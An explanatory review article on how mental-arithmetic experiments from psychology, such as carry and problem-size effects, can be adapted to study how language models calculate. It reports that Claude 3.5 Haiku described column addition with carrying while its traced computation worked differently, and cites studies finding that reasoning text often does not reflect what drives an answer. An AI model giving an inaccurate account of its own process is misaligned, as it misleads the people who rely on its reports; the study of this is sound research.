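# Using mental-arithmetic experiments to infer how language models calculate

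## The basic ideas of mental-arithmetic experiments and of language models

Psychologists use mental-arithmetic experiments to find out how people calculate in their heads. The experimenter sets problems that differ in some chosen respect, such as the size of the numbers, and records how long people take and how often they make mistakes. Differences in speed and errors are evidence about the strategy, meaning the sequence of internal steps that leads from a problem to its answer. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking studies, reports that people of all ages use several strategies: counting, transforming the problem and recalling answers from memory. More recently, researchers have used the same designs to study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can also answer a sum without showing any working.

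The problems 36 + 59 and 32 + 63 both have the answer 95. In 36 + 59 the units add up to 15, so a 1 has to be added to the tens column (the carry). In 32 + 63 the units add up to 5, so there is no carry. If people are slower and make more mistakes on 36 + 59, the size of the answer and the number of digits can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both problems. Unless the problems differ in some other way that matters, some step between seeing the problem and answering it must be sensitive to the carry, even though no one has observed that step.

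Much can go wrong with the condition that nothing else differs. The digits 6 and 9 are larger than 2 and 3, so the problems differ in digit size as well as in carrying. Someone may also remember that 36 and 59 make 95 instead of adding them. Even a difference due only to carrying would not show what the carry-sensitive step consists of. In people, the method has had clear successes, but some disputes have gone on for decades.

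### Three effects in people

The carry effect is the finding that people solve problems with a carry more slowly or less accurately than matched problems without one. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems hard, illustrates it with another same-answer pair, 14 + 9 and 11 + 12. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, measured the effect in men in a brain scanner. The men saw an addition with two candidate answers below it and pressed a button for the correct one. The carry and no-carry problems had matching sums. The men took 2,102 milliseconds on average and chose wrongly 10% of the time on problems with a carry, compared with 1,855 milliseconds and 6% on problems without one.

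Psychologists usually attribute this to working memory, people's limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind. People have to remember the carried 1 while they add the tens, and adding it is one more operation. *Developmental fronto-parietal shift of brain activation during mental arithmetic across the lifespan* cites demonstrations of the effect in children, adolescents, young adults and the elderly, and gives the same explanation.

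Klein and colleagues also found that response times rose steadily with the sum of the units digits, whether or not there was a carry. In their regression, each extra point in the units sum added about 44 milliseconds and each extra point in the tens sum about 120. Once the equation included those terms, the presence of a carry explained no significant further variation. Even without any term for carrying, these figures make 36 + 59 about 320 milliseconds slower than 32 + 63, the opening pair, because its units sum is ten points higher and its tens sum one point lower. Carries and large units sums are so closely correlated (0.86 in these problems) that response times can hardly separate their effects, and Klein and colleagues concluded, partly from the brain scans, that both play a part. A difference on this one pair would therefore be weak evidence for a carrying step.

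The problem-size effect is the finding that people get slower or less accurate as the numbers in a problem grow, so they take longer over 9 × 8 than over 2 × 3. Prado, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, compare two standard explanations. One is that people recall the answers to both small and large problems, but large problems are harder to recall because they come up less often at school and more wrong answers compete with the right one. For example, 8 × 6 brings to mind 56 as well as 48. The other is that people recall the small answers but calculate the large ones, for instance by turning 8 × 9 into 8 × 10 − 8, which takes longer. Prado and colleagues had adults judge whether answers to single-digit multiplications were right. American participants took 144 milliseconds longer on large problems than on small ones,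 and Chinese participants took 52 milliseconds longer. From brain scans, Prado and colleagues argued that the effect comes more from calculation in the Americans and more from the effort of recall in the Chinese. If they are right, the same effect has different causes in different people. *Neural Basis of Simple Arithmetic Processing in a Native and Second Language* found the usual effect in second-language learners and also used brain scans, because the behavioural results fit both explanations.

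The exact size of the effect can help show how people calculate. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes an early study by Groen and Parkman, in which each unit of the smaller number added about 410 milliseconds to first graders' response times but only 20 to adults'. Groen and Parkman inferred that first graders count and adults recall the answer.

Dual-task interference is the loss of performance when someone has to do a second task at the same time. Cragg, Richardson and colleagues explain in *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (2017) that the method assumes working memory has a limited capacity. If a second task that fills working memory makes people worse at adding, then adding must use working memory too. But doing any two things at once worsens performance, so the experiment also needs a control task that is just as distracting but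 puts little or no load on working memory.

Cragg and colleagues had children and students solve additions while animal names played through headphones, one every three seconds. In the control condition, they clicked whenever they heard "dog". In the memory condition, they clicked whenever a name repeated the one before it, so they had to keep updating what they remembered. Adults who solved the problems by breaking them into parts took 1,483 milliseconds with no second task, 1,675 while listening for "dog" and 1,858 while listening for repeats. Only the 183-millisecond difference between the control and memory conditions is evidence about working memory, because both conditions required listening and clicking. Without the control condition, the researchers would have attributed the full 375-millisecond slowdown to working memory.

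Researchers have also used the dual-task method to study the carry effect. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) point out that people must briefly store the partial results of a long calculation. They cite dual-task studies in which carrying and borrowing load working memory more heavily.

### What a language model does with the same problem

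A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. The current kind of model, the transformer, passes the tokens through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers process the information at each position. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

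The number of forward passes a model needs to produce an answer depends on how its tokens divide up numbers. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares three small models on additions such as 147 + 255 = 402. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B have a separate token for each digit, so they need three passes to produce 402. Llama-3-8B has tokens of up to three digits, so it needs only one.

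A child adding on paper starts with the units and carries leftward. A model that writes its answer digit by digit starts with the leftmost digit, which is harder because that digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right. For 36 + 59, the model has to output the 9 of 95 before the 5. The tens digits sum to only 8, so the 9 requires a carry from the units. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, which would not produce a carry on its own. But the units sum to 12, and the carried 1 turns the 9 into 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds. A carry that passes through a column whose digits sum to 9 and changes the next column too is called a cascading carry. Because of it, the first digit of the answer, 4 instead of 3, depends on the last digits of the two numbers.

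*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) also points out that, in three-digit addition in general, a chain of carries from the smaller positions can change the leading digit. One remedy in training is to reverse the digits. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) includes a version of addition that puts the units first in both the problem and the answer, so that the carries move in the same direction as the writing.

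A model may not calculate digits in the order it outputs them. It completes a full forward pass before outputting the first digit, and in principle it could work out every column during that pass and output only the leftmost result. A model with three-digit tokens has to output all three digits of 402 together. Experiments are needed to find out how far ahead a digit-by-digit model calculates.

All this affects how far interpretations of human results apply to models. The digits of the problem stay in a model's input, so it does not have to remember them as a person does after hearing a question read out. If a model does worse on 36 + 59 than on 32 + 63, an overloaded working memory is only one possible explanation. Another is the need to output the tens digit early. A model also does not take longer over a hard sum in the way a person does, because each forward pass goes through the same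 layers whatever the problem, so experimenters have to look for other signs of difficulty, beginning with errors.

### Direct answers and written reasoning

A direct answer is one that a model gives without first writing out any reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave versions of the Olmo 3 model each addition problem twice, asking once for only the answer and once for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. When the model reasons in writing, it may produce something like "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", which every later forward pass can take as input. This makes the task closer to arithmetic on paper than to mental arithmetic. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in the version that had gone through all of Olmo's training stages, but two earlier versions showed no significant gain.

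When a model answers directly, everything between the equals sign and "95" happens inside its forward passes, and an observer sees only the problem and the result, so a direct answer is the counterpart of mental arithmetic. Written reasoning shows at least some of the intermediate results. However, each small step, such as 6 + 9, is still computed in forward passes that nobody sees, and the final answer may not depend on every written step. Many chatbots now write reasoning tokens, which are text a model produces for itself before it answers, and some services do not show them to the user. An answer that follows such text is not a direct answer, even if the visible reply is short.

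A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong, so asking for one can't replace an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and got 95. Asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the computation, they found a rough estimate of the sum and an exact calculation of the last digit running in parallel. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the two differ because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Psychologists have a related problem with people's reports of their own strategies. Prado and colleagues cite work arguing that these reports shift with the instructions and may not reliably separate calculation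 from recall.

### Looking inside, and why behaviour still matters

Researchers can in principle record every internal state of a language model exactly, which they cannot do with a person. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as a digit of the answer, from those states. If the probe succeeds on problems it was not trained on, the states contain that information, though the model may not use it. Baeumel and colleagues, for instance, trained probes on 4,500 additions and tested them on 500 more to see which digits of the answer were already readable while the model was producing the first one.

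In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state and check whether its answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Lindsey and colleagues found a component in Claude 3.5 Haiku that becomes active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. In a text where the model was about to complete a year as 1995, they replaced that component with the one for 9 and 9. The model then predicted 1998, as expected if the component supplies the last digit. Probes and interventions can give different results for the same quantity. Dalton could use probes to read the carry from Olmo's internal states, but changing those states did not reliably change the answer as a different carry would.

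Behavioural experiments are still useful because both tools need access to the model's internals. Many leading models are closed, meaning that outsiders can send them questions and read the replies but cannot see the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Lindsey and colleagues could trace Claude's calculations because their employer built it. Dalton chose Olmo 3 because its developers had released the weights of a reasoning model and of versions from each stage of its later training.

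A behavioural experiment needs only a model's replies, so it can be run on closed models. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) tested the closed models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo alongside open ones, using word problems modelled on research with children. One of its tests compared problems with and without a carry. This test used larger numbers because children may recall the answers to small sums, which could erase the effect of the carry.

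Behavioural experiments are also far easier to run in large numbers. Anthropic estimated that understanding one traced computation takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By contrast, Baeumel and colleagues gave each of their models 5,000 different sums for every number of addends from two to eleven.

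## How well the experiments have revealed strategies in people

### The min model

The best-known attempt to infer a strategy from response times is the study of first graders that Groen and Parkman published in 1972. The children saw additions no larger than 5 + 4 and answered by pressing one of ten buttons labelled 0 to 9. Groen and Parkman supposed that a child has something like a mental counter, which the child sets once to a starting number and then moves up one unit at a time. As Widaman, Geary and colleagues (1989) explain in *A Componential Model for Mental Addition*, this gives five possible strategies, depending on where the counter starts. They need different numbers of steps for the same problem:

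| Counter starts at | Steps for 3 + 6 | Steps for 6 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 9 | 9 |
| the first number | 6 | 3 |
| the second number | 3 | 6 |
| the smaller number | 6 | 6 |
| the larger number | 3 | 3 |

If every step takes equally long, the response time is a + b × (number of steps), where a is the time spent reading the problem and pressing the button and b is the time per step. A child who starts from the larger number solves 3 + 6 by thinking "6, 7, 8, 9". That child should take the same time on 3 + 5, which also needs three steps, and should be faster by b on 2 + 6, which needs two.

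The last of the five strategies fitted the children's times best, so Groen and Parkman concluded that first graders count on from the larger number. Psychologists call this the min model, because the number of steps equals the minimum of the two numbers. At 410 milliseconds per step, the counting in 3 + 6 would take about 1.2 seconds. Ties (problems with two equal numbers, such as 3 + 3) were an exception. Children solved them faster, and the times did not seem to grow with the numbers, so Groen and Parkman suggested that children recall those answers.

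The model did well for fifteen years. Siegler reports in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that its prediction held for groups of children and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education. But Widaman and colleagues point out that the same response times support a quite different strategy equally well, in which people picture the numbers as lengths and move the shorter one to the end of the longer. Because of this mimicry, the model's good fit never ruled out the other strategy.

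### Siegler's objection to averaging

The more damaging problem was that children did not use the min strategy for most of their answers. Siegler's 1987 study timed young children's additions in the usual way but also used their accounts of how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as in the earlier studies. But the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, and most children used at least three. Siegler lists counting from one, the min strategy and recall as the most common at this age.

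Siegler then sorted the times by the strategy the child had reported. On trials where children said they had counted on from the larger number, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in times, more than in the data as a whole or in past studies. On trials with each of the other four strategies, it accounted for less than 40%, and other predictors did better.

Average solution times can rise with the smaller number even if nobody solves the problems by counting up by that number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child recalls an answer in 1 second and takes 4 seconds whenever recall fails, whatever the problem. If recall fails on 10% of problems where the smaller number is 1, 20% where it is 2 and 30% where it is 3, the average times are 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 seconds. A researcher could easily mistake this steady increase of 300 milliseconds per unit for the time one counting step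 takes. Real children do shift between strategies in roughly this way. According to Siegler, they recall answers most often when both numbers are small and count from one mainly when both are large. Analysing each child separately does not solve the problem, because a single child uses several strategies.

The result is also evidence that the children were not making up their accounts, since sorting the times by made-up accounts would not have improved the fit of the min model so much. Still, individual reports can be wrong. Siegler and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, gave four- and five-year-olds who did not yet know the min strategy seven problems a day for about thirty sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered it. Some of them said that they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Siegler and Jenkins could tell because they had also recorded the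 sessions on video.

The same study showed that the choice of problems can change the strategy being studied. When the experimenters introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one, the children's use of the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which they counted at all. It stayed high when they returned to ordinary problems like 7 + 4. An experimenter who had included a few such problems to extend the range would have changed how the children solved the rest.

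How much people mix strategies depends on their age and the task. In *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, which followed young children for three years, 58 children used one finger strategy and 40 used two at the fourth of seven tests. By the last test, 62 used one, mostly counting on, and 9 used two. Longer numbers give children more strategies to choose from. A child can work out 34 + 68 as 30 + 60 plus 4 + 8, or as 34 + 70 − 2. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found nine strategies among third and fifth graders, and the older children used more of them.

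### Recall or fast counting in adults

Groen and Parkman thought that 20 milliseconds per unit was too fast for adults to be counting. They proposed that adults recall almost every answer and count only when recall fails, on about 5% of trials. Counting at 400 milliseconds per step on 5% of trials gives an average of 20 milliseconds per unit. Groen and Parkman themselves therefore explained the slope as an average over two strategies.

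Most psychologists accepted that adults recall the answers to small sums but disagreed about why larger ones take longer. In 1978, Ashcraft and Battaglia found that response times rose with the square of the sum, rather than linearly, as counting would predict, and suggested that people search a stored addition table. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, object that this finding came from 12 participants and that the sum and its square were almost perfectly correlated (0.966) in the problems used. It is hard to separate the effects of such closely correlated predictors in a regression.

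Barrouillet and Thevenot had better data for the smallest sums, from 91 students who each solved all 16 additions of the numbers 1 to 4 six times. Except when the two numbers were the same, times rose steadily as either number increased. For example, 2 + 1 took 673 milliseconds on average and 2 + 4 took 768. Barrouillet and Thevenot concluded that adults still count, or at least move along a mental number sequence, but so quickly that it feels like remembering. Almost everyone in the field had assumed that adults simply recall these answers. Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that familiarity explains the difference in times, because in reading experiments people respond only about 15 milliseconds faster to a word that is fifty times as common as another.

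In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (2016), Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet extended the test to all 81 additions of the numbers 1 to 9, with 90 adults. They also asked participants about their strategies, but in a separate session after the timed ones, because earlier research had found that asking people how they solve problems changes how they solve them. The main analyses used only participants who said they recalled all the very small sums and nearly all sums up to 10. Even these people took steadily longer as the numbers being added grew from 1 to 4. On the other small sums, their times were compatible with recall. Uittenhove and colleagues suggest that fast counting works only within the roughly four items a person can attend to at once.

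If they are right, adults sincerely report recall when they are counting, and the method that worked well for Siegler with children fails with adults. But the argument from times also assumes that recall would not slow down in the same steady way. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues (2001), in *Storage and retrieval of addition facts*, describe a model by Campbell in which competition from wrong answers can produce a problem-size effect through recall alone. They remark that the competing models all fit the data reasonably well.

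A different kind of experiment challenges the recall account more strongly. Barrouillet and Thevenot describe work by Fayol and Thevenot, who showed adults the plus or minus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. This made them faster at addition and subtraction but not at multiplication. People cannot recall the answer to a problem they have not yet seen, but seeing a plus sign could start a general procedure for adding. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, used the same effect to study children and teenagers, and concluded that counting becomes automatic at around 13. A brain-imaging study, *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, also supports automatic counting. It found a region that responded to problem size in eight- and nine-year-olds, some of whom still count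 openly. Activity there increased with age, but only for numbers up to 4. If older children had switched to recall, that region might have been expected to play a smaller role.

The latest results are mixed. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, gave single-digit additions to 61 first and sixth graders. For ties, the problem-size effect had disappeared by sixth grade, which suggests a move from counting to recall. For other problems, it was present in both grades. They argue that this does not fit the theory of automatic counting, which assigns different strategies to very small and slightly larger sums, and that recall explains it better. However, their older children were about 12, and Poletti and colleagues put the change at around 13, so the children may have been slightly too young for the results to be strong evidence against the theory.

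*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) allows that both sides may be partly right. It simulates a learner who chooses between counting and recall according to which should be quicker, and who counts faster with practice. The simulation reproduced results from adults who spent three weeks learning sums with letters, such as A + 3 = D, including the surprising finding that they memorised larger problems before smaller ones. Both strategies were still in use at the end of training. A mix of the two also seems the most plausible reading of the human evidence, though the proportions are unknown. However, Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) showed that a single difference in response times on letter sums is not enough to infer a change from counting to recall.

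### Longer additions and the carry

Widaman and colleagues wanted a single account that also covered longer additions. They had 23 students judge whether the answers to 800 additions were right. There were four sets of 200 problems: two single-digit numbers, a single-digit and a two-digit number, two two-digit numbers, and three single-digit numbers. In all four sets, the product of the digits in a column was the best predictor of response time. Butterworth and colleagues report that the equation for single-digit sums was 926 + 7.91 × product, in milliseconds, which gives about 973 ms for 2 + 3 and 1,353 ms for 6 + 9.

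Widaman and colleagues explain why the time taken to add two digits would depend on their product by proposing a stored table in which activation spreads from one corner until it reaches the answer. The activation has to cover a rectangle whose sides are the two digits, so its area is their product. Ties, such as 3 + 3, don't fit this account well because they show no problem-size effect, and Butterworth and colleagues criticise Widaman and colleagues for arbitrarily setting the product to zero for ties in their general equation. Barrouillet and Thevenot's data from students don't fit the equation well either. It predicts that 2 + 3 should take about 16 milliseconds longer than 1 + 4, but averaged over both orders of the numbers, 2 + 3 took 9 milliseconds less.

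The equation for longer problems had a separate term for the carry, to estimate how much time carrying adds beyond the effect of digit size. The product of the units digits is 54 in 36 + 59 and 6 in 32 + 63, so the first problem should take longer even without the time needed to carry. Klein and colleagues, who used digit sums instead of products, found no significant additional effect of carrying. The estimated time for a carry may therefore depend on which measure of digit size the researcher uses.

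Carrying can also change the strategy. *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, a study of multiplication, cites work by Imbo and colleagues for the view that a carry requires an extra calculation step. It adds that this step makes practice less likely to fix the answer in memory, so people are less likely to recall it. The carry effect in average response times may therefore combine the time for the extra step with the time lost by recalling fewer answers. Similarly, the extra load on working memory in the dual-task studies that Hitch and colleagues cite could come from holding the carried 1 in mind, or from calculating more of the carry problems and recalling fewer.

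Some carries even seem to help. *Decade effects in mental addition* compared 3,128 individual steps from people adding up lists of numbers. Steps that landed exactly on the next multiple of ten, such as 37 + 3, were faster than steps that fell short of it or went past it. In column addition, 37 + 3 requires a carry but 34 + 3 does not. The problem-size effect can't explain the advantage of landing on a ten over falling short, since larger numbers are slower to add and more likely to reach the next ten. Perhaps people know the pairs that make ten especially well. Still, someone adding 37 and 3 mentally doesn't have to follow the written method.

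### A dual-task result that did not replicate

Dual-task studies have also tried to identify which kind of working memory each operation uses. *No Clear Support for Differential Influences of Visuospatial and Phonological Resources* (Chen, Bailey and Jaeggi, 2022) re-examined the most striking of these studies, by Lee and Kang (2002). Lee and Kang had ten Korean students multiply and subtract with no second task, while repeating a nonsense word, and while remembering the shape and position of an object. They expected multiplication to depend on memory for speech sounds, because people learn multiplication tables by reciting them, and subtraction to depend on something like a mental number line.

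The results matched the prediction almost too neatly. With the nonsense word, multiplication took about 1,170 milliseconds and subtraction 993. With the object, subtraction was slower. Chen and colleagues calculated the effect sizes as d = 2.39 and d = 3.35, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. Each second task had almost no effect on the operation it was not supposed to disturb.

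Two later studies did not find the full pattern. Imbo and LeFevre found extra multiplication errors under the speech-based task in Chinese students but not in Canadian ones. Cavdaroglu and Knops adjusted the second tasks to be equally hard for each person and found no difference between the operations. Chen and colleagues then ran a larger test as a registered report, which meant committing to their predictions and analyses before collecting the data. They recruited 100 students, 22 of whom had learned most of their mathematics in China. Each student did both operations with no second task, while remembering a string of letters, and while remembering the positions of dots in a grid. In a first session, the researchers measured how many letters and dots each student could remember, so that they could make the two memory tasks about equally difficult.

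Remembering either letters or dots slowed the students by an average of 143 milliseconds in multiplication and 139 in subtraction, and reduced accuracy by about 3% in each. But which operation suffered more did not reliably depend on the type of memory task. For response times, the data favoured a model without an interaction between memory task and operation by a factor of about six. In subtraction, the only sign of a difference was that letters reduced accuracy slightly more than dots, the opposite of the prediction. The Chinese-educated students did not show the predicted pattern either, although with 22 people that test was weak. Chen and colleagues allow that small specific effects may exist, but the results are hard to reconcile with effects as large as those Lee and Kang reported.

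A second task may also disturb more than the researcher intends. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Hubber and colleagues in which remembering coloured patterns seemed to affect how people added, but the task also required participants to keep updating what they remembered. When the experimenters removed the updating, the effect disappeared. Chen and colleagues used only subtractions without borrowing, so their result does not show whether carrying or borrowing needs working memory.

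### What carries over to a new subject

Siegler's objection applies to any subject that solves some problems one way and some another, because the average of its results can fit a strategy it seldom uses. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, already doubted that results from group data were valid for individuals, and set out to fit models to each child. Siegler's results show that the analysis must also separate each child's trials by strategy. Once the strategy on each trial is known, response times become much more informative. *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* gives a method for estimating the time per step in such cases, and applies it to min counting in data from a study of 200 seventh graders. A language model's account of its own arithmetic can be wrong, so the experimenter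 needs another way to sort the trials, such as by type of problem or error.

Predictions should be exact, and researchers should fix them before they see the data. Widaman and colleagues noticed that Ashcraft and Battaglia's stored table did not predict the equation they had used to support it. The table's rows and columns are spaced by the squares of the numbers, which implies that times depend on a² + b², or 34 for 5 + 3. The equation used (a + b)², which is 64. Chen and colleagues analysed the easy memory tasks, the hard ones and the first block separately as well as together. In the hard condition alone, multiplication was significantly slower with letters than with dots, by 39 milliseconds, as Lee and Kang's theory predicts. Without a plan fixed in advance, a researcher could have reported that one comparison as a successful replication.

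## What to measure when there is no reaction time

Groen and Parkman could infer from response times that people were counting, because each extra step takes extra time. An ordinary language model shows no equivalent delay, because every forward pass takes practically the same amount of computation, however hard the problem.

The delay before a reply appears depends largely on factors other than the calculation itself, such as the hardware, the number of other users and the length of the reply. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, one team comparing models with people did not use processing time because it depends on hardware. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six models on multiple-choice questions about surgery. GPT-4o took a median of 0.2 seconds both on questions it got right and on those it got wrong, while the reasoning model o3 took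 2.0 seconds when right and 2.5 when wrong. Because o3 writes reasoning tokens before it answers, it probably spent the extra half second writing more text, which an experimenter can count directly.

Experimenters have four main substitutes for reaction time:

| Measure | What it measures | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The share of problems answered wrongly | The replies |
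| Probability margin | How far the correct answer is ahead of the likeliest wrong one | The probabilities of the output tokens |
| Reasoning length | How much text the model writes before answering | The text, or the provider's token count |
| Settling layer | How deep in the model the answer becomes readable | The internal states, and so usually the weights |

### Errors and probabilities

The error rate is the only one of the four measures that works on any model. But each answer is only right or wrong, so it gives less information than a graded response time, and the experimenter has to pool many problems. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 90%, sampling error alone can shift the measured accuracy by about four percentage points in either direction.

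A model may be marked wrong for reasons other than miscalculation. It may misread a number because of how its tokens divide it, or give the right answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. The answer key may also be wrong. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test of 67 models, used 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 as its hardest problem. The product has 18 digits, and in the first version of the test JavaScript rounded it, so the program compared the models' answers with a wrong one. Computing the answer key with exact integers prevents this error.

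Probabilities give a graded value for each problem. The usual measure is the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival:

margin = log p(correct answer) − log p(likeliest wrong answer)

As an invented example, suppose a model answering 36 + 59 gives 95 a probability of 0.90 and 85 a probability of 0.06. The margin is log(0.90 / 0.06), or about 2.7 in natural logarithms. If the probabilities of the same two answers for 32 + 63 are 0.99 and 0.002, the margin is about 6.2. A model that always outputs its most likely answer gets both problems right, so its accuracy would not show that the margin was smaller for 36 + 59. Some evidence also links the margin to human speed. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, cites a study of logical reasoning in which models had larger margins on the problems that people answered faster.

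The margin is harder to calculate when an answer spans several tokens. If each digit is a token, the probability of 95 is the probability of 9 multiplied by the probability of 5 given that 9 came first. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compared only the first tokens of the right and wrong answers. That works for Springfield and Chicago, but it can't distinguish 95 from 94 because both begin with the same digit. For longer answers, the experimenter can score a list of plausible errors, such as the answer with the carry left out.

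The correct answer may also get a low probability for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. A chatbot may be likely to start with "The answer is" or bold formatting, which leaves less probability for the number. Hu and colleagues tested models without chat training for this reason. Conversely, a model may give the answer to 25 + 25 a high probability simply because that sum was common in its training data. Many closed services return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or return none.

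### Reasoning length and human times

The best-known comparison between models and human response times uses the length of the models' reasoning. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timing the people and counting the models' reasoning tokens. The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids. The main model was DeepSeek-R1.

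Within each task, problems that took people longer tended to draw longer reasoning from the model. Davidson reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average as 0.57, along with a correlation of 0.97 between the tasks' average human times and average token counts. The 0.97 figure comes from only seven points, and the tasks differ enormously. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the grid puzzles were the most.

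The size of such correlations depends heavily on averaging. Davidson had 1,854 people and six models judge which of two social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. For single decisions, the time people took and the length of the models' reasoning correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. Averaging over similar pairs of posts raised the correlations to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging is reasonable because it removes a lot of irrelevant variation, such as delays from distracted people. But a high correlation between averages does not mean that token counts can predict how long a particular person will take on a particular problem.

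Some of the correlation may also come from reading. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), problem length correlated with people's response times at 0.669, so the analysis removed the effect of length from both response times and token counts. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), however, used made-up words and found no consistent correlation between reasoning tokens and human response times, and none at all for DeepSeek-R1.

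Even when token counts rise with difficulty, they can't be treated like the times in the min model, where each counting step added a fixed amount. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes tests of ten reasoning models on pairs of mathematics problems combined into one question. If effort were additive, each combined question would take as many tokens as the total for its two parts asked separately, but this was not true of any of the models.

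The length of a model's reasoning can also reflect familiarity or padding. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained models from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm, so the amount of work each maze required was known exactly. On unfamiliar kinds of maze, text length was only loosely related to that amount. The two correlated in only a few cases, where the mazes were close to the training examples. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the last part of a model's reasoning often contributes nothing to the answer. On school mathematics problems with six reasoning steps, anything after the fifth had a negligible or harmful influence.

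A more basic objection is that two systems can find the same problems hard without solving them in the same way. Someone who adds column by column and someone who counts up from the larger number will both take longer over 36 + 59 than over 2 + 3, though their steps have almost nothing in common. Hu and Wang attribute the general objection to Dujmović, who argued in a published response to de Varda and colleagues that correlated behaviour does not justify conclusions about a shared mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was about how much effort each problem takes and did not require a shared algorithm. Davidson similarly argues that systems that differ internally can still spend effort alike if each has adapted to the task. This is a fair defence of the original study, but it also means that the correlation can't identify a strategy.

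Vankov and colleagues found that reasoning models write at length even about 2 + 2, and that changing a model's effort setting barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. They concluded that length may be a learned habit of verbosity, a separate doubt that Hu and Wang also describe.

Hu and Wang looked for finer agreement between human response times and the token counts of two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at three effort settings. Their arithmetic problems varied in the operation, the carry, the number of addends and the number of digits. The models used more tokens on the harder type of problem in 47 of 48 comparisons. People showed a significant carry effect when the problems were written in digits (p = 0.007) but not when they were written in words (p = 0.26). The larger model also showed a significant carry effect with digits, but the result was weaker when both models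 were pooled (p of about 0.08).

This is evidence against a fixed template for every sum, but it is weaker than it looks. The effort settings barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic, so the three sets of results are close to one measurement repeated three times. And finding a significant effect in only one of the two formats does not show that the effects differ in size, which would need a direct test.

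In any case, reasoning length can't be used for mental arithmetic, because a direct answer has no reasoning tokens to count.

### The layer at which the answer becomes readable

All the layers run for every token, but the answer may form in an early layer or a late one. To find out which, researchers take the model's internal state after each layer and apply the step that normally turns the final state into token probabilities. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

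Hu and colleagues used it on 18 language models and two image models. One task was to name capital cities, including cases where a bigger city might come to mind first, such as Chicago for Illinois. The mid-sized model OLMo-2 13B tended to favour the wrong city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. The largest model, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the capital throughout. As a counterpart to decision time, they recorded the layer from which the correct answer stayed ahead of the wrong one. In many cases, this and other measures of change across the layers improved predictions of human accuracy and speed beyond those from the final probabilities alone.

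Other studies have found similar relations outside arithmetic. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer that an image model needed to solve a trial. The correlation was 0.80, but it was between averages over groups of trials. Controlling for the model's confidence left a correlation of 0.16.

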